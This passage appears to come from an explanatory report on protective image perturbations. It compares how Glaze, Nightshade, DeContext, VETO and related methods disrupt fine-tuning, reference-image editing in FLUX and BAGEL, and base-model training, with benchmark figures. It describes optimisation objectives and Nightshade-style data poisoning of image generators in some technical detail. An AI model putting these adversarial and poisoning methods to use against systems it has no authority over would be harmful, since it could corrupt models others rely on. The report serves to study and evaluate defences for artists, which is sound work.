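The predictor is nearly as accurate as a trial fine-tuning, partly because a single fine-tuning is a noisy test. If two runs differ by 0.153 by chance alone, even a predictor that gave each artwork's true average would be off by about 0.11. The predictor's error of 0.166 is also large compared with the 0.40 threshold for sufficient protection. If the errors follow a bell curve, an artwork with a predicted score of 0.50 has roughly a one in four chance of actually scoring below the threshold.

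The predictor may be most useful for warning artists, who could then decide not to post a picture. When the forger used noisy upscaling, the predictor predicted that no available method would sufficiently protect 48 per cent of the artworks. At the strongest setting, 33 per cent of these were sufficiently protected after all, compared with 74 per cent of the others. PATINA does not cover Glaze, so Glaze users can't get these warnings from it.

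The method can adapt to some changes. When the researchers left one protection method out of training and used five test artworks to correct the overall level of the predictions, the typical error was 0.194, compared with 0.232 for the average. With similar corrections, the predictor also worked for Stable Diffusion XL.

### Copying from a reference image

Image generators can now copy from a picture without being fine-tuned on it. A user can give an editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext one photograph and ask for the same person in a new scene. The editor encodes the photograph as tokens, places them in one sequence with the tokens of the prompt and the new picture, and uses attention to carry details from the photograph into the new picture. The model's parameters stay fixed, so a perturbation can't train the model to make a wrong association. To interfere with the edit, the perturbation has to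 mislead the encoder or disrupt the attention while the editor is running.

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried raising the training loss of FLUX.1 Kontext, much as AdvDM does with older models. This only blurred the results slightly and changed the lighting, and faces stayed recognisable. They then switched off all attention from the new picture's tokens to the reference image's tokens. This made the output depend only on the prompt, which identified this attention as what a defence should block.

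An image owner can't change someone else's copy of the model, so DeContext looks for a perturbation that has a similar effect. It maximises

1 − r

where r is the average share of attention that goes from the new picture's tokens to the reference's tokens. The program concentrates on the earliest denoising steps and on the layers where the reference has the most influence. It draws on 60 different editing prompts, because the owner doesn't know what a later user will ask for.

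The researchers asked FLUX.1 Kontext for "a photo of this person" for 50 people from each of two face datasets. Protection reduced the face-similarity score from 0.78 to 0.16 on one dataset and from 0.79 to 0.12 on the other. The pictures still showed realistic faces, but of other people. On Step1X-Edit, another diffusion transformer, the score for the same prompt fell from 0.62 to 0.13. Protection was weaker for some other prompts. When the prompt asked for the person looking at a mirror, FLUX.1 Kontext's score fell only from 0.72 to 0.36.

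Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, argue that reducing attention to the reference is not enough, because the little that remains can still go to the most informative places. Their method spreads the attention out by maximising its entropy,

−Σ A · log A

where A stands for the attention weights between the reference and the new picture, in both directions. Suppose a token in the new picture gives 90 per cent of its attention to one spot in the reference and 10 per cent to another. The entropy is about 0.33. If it divides its attention equally among 100 spots, the entropy is 4.6, and the token receives a blend of all of them instead of, say, the shape of an eye.

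They tested VETO on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. In half of the 300 tasks in their own benchmark, the editor had to put the subject of a picture into a new scene. People judged whether each edit followed the request, kept the subject recognisable and looked convincing. The table shows the share of successful edits on these tasks and how much each protection changed the original picture. EditShield, an older tool, pushes the encoder's output away from its output for the clean picture. The researchers set each method to the strength that gave the best balance between protection and visible change.

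| Protection | FLUX.2: successful edits | LPIPS | FIBO-Edit: successful edits | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 0 | 58.7% | 0 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 7.3% | 0.22 | 41.3% | 0.37 |
| EditShield | 6.0% | 0.16 | 29.3% | 0.51 |
| DeContext | 50.7% | 0.21 | 34.7% | 0.23 |
| VETO | 7.3% | 0.05 | 16.7% | 0.24 |

Shen and colleagues had called protections for U-Net models useless against these newer editors. The FLUX.2 results contradict this, because both encoder attacks stopped most edits when computed on FLUX.2's own encoder. But these attacks had to alter images much more visibly than VETO did. DeContext did far worse here than in its developers' tests, possibly because the main comparison allowed 100 optimisation steps instead of 800.

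VETO's changes to images had an LPIPS of 0.05 on FLUX.2, which matches Glaze's usual budget, but they were far larger on FIBO-Edit. Like PhotoGuard, VETO needs the editor's parameters, but a perturbation computed on one version of FLUX.2 transferred to several variants. On a smaller model from the same family, it cut successful edits from 70 to 4 per cent, as judged by an AI model. To cover both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, the researchers computed one perturbation using the two editors together.

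Ordinary processing weakens the protection considerably. Grebe and colleagues made the protection sturdier by optimising it over randomly transformed copies of each picture. After JPEG compression and resizing, which imitate what a social media site does to an upload, edits to the protected pictures still succeeded 55 per cent as often as edits to unprotected ones. The sturdier version had an LPIPS of 0.19, close to the 0.2 that only a third of the artists in the Glaze survey accepted.

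### Editors with two encoders

Some newer models read a reference image in two ways. BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images, has one encoder for appearance, like Stable Diffusion's, and another for meaning. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a perturbation misleads one encoder, BAGEL can still get information about a face from the other.

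The test used 80 photographs of 20 people, with changes of up to 8 levels. With a prompt for the person to smile and hold a book, the face-similarity score was 0.48 without protection, 0.36 with AdvDM, 0.20 with PhotoGuard and 0.19 with Mist. Attacking the encoder for meaning gave 0.29. The older tools therefore still removed some of the likeness, but BAGEL itself scored the edited pictures as meeting 64 to 88 per cent of the prompt's requirements.

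Tan's group then moved the outputs of both encoders away from their normal values and made the two encoders disagree. The similarity score fell to 0.00, and the pictures met none of the prompt's requirements. Without the term that makes the encoders disagree, the score was 0.31. With the full method, compressing the protected photographs as JPEGs raised the score from 0.00 to 0.30.

These results concern people, objects and scenes, so they don't show whether a cloak can stop an editor from drawing a new subject in the style of a supplied painting. Style may be harder to block, because a palette or brushwork appears all over a picture and could survive even when attention is spread evenly. *Copying As Defense* (2026) warns that a protection against one kind of manipulation may do little against another. Glaze made little difference to direct editing in Tang and colleagues' tests on Stable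 Diffusion 1.5, so those tests give no reason to expect it to stop a newer editor.

### Base models and nine million downloads

Images altered with Nightshade have to get through a company's data preparation before they can affect a base model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that 95 per cent of the captions it used to train DALL-E 3 were machine-written. For Stable Diffusion 3, in 2024, Stability AI used original and machine-written captions in equal parts. It also removed near-duplicate pictures and those with low automatic ratings for attractiveness.

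None of these steps targets Nightshade. New captions barely weakened the attack in its developers' tests. Removing duplicates would reduce many copies of one poisoned picture to a single copy, but should leave a hundred different poisoned photographs of dogs in place. If the clean original of a picture is also online, the company might keep either version. A rating program might reject some pictures whose perturbation is visible. A company could also add a detector such as LightShed without telling anyone.

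No one appears to have publicly measured Nightshade's effect on a deployed commercial model. Outsiders generally can't see what a company trained its model on, and if a model draws a dog badly, there could be many causes other than Nightshade. Nightshade may have had an effect, but there is no evidence that it has damaged a commercial generator. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar gap for protective perturbations in general, and say that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks "remains scarce".

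The nearly nine million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade show that many people want such tools, but they don't fill this gap. The figure combines both programs, and Glaze isn't designed to corrupt base models. It may also count the same person several times, since users have to download new versions, and Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page now offers version 2.2. Downloads also don't measure how many altered pictures people publish.

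A poisoned picture affects a base model only if a company collects it and keeps it after filtering, along with enough others that target the same concept. A million poisoned pictures spread over thousands of subjects could have less effect on what the model generates for the word "dog" than a few thousand that all show dogs.
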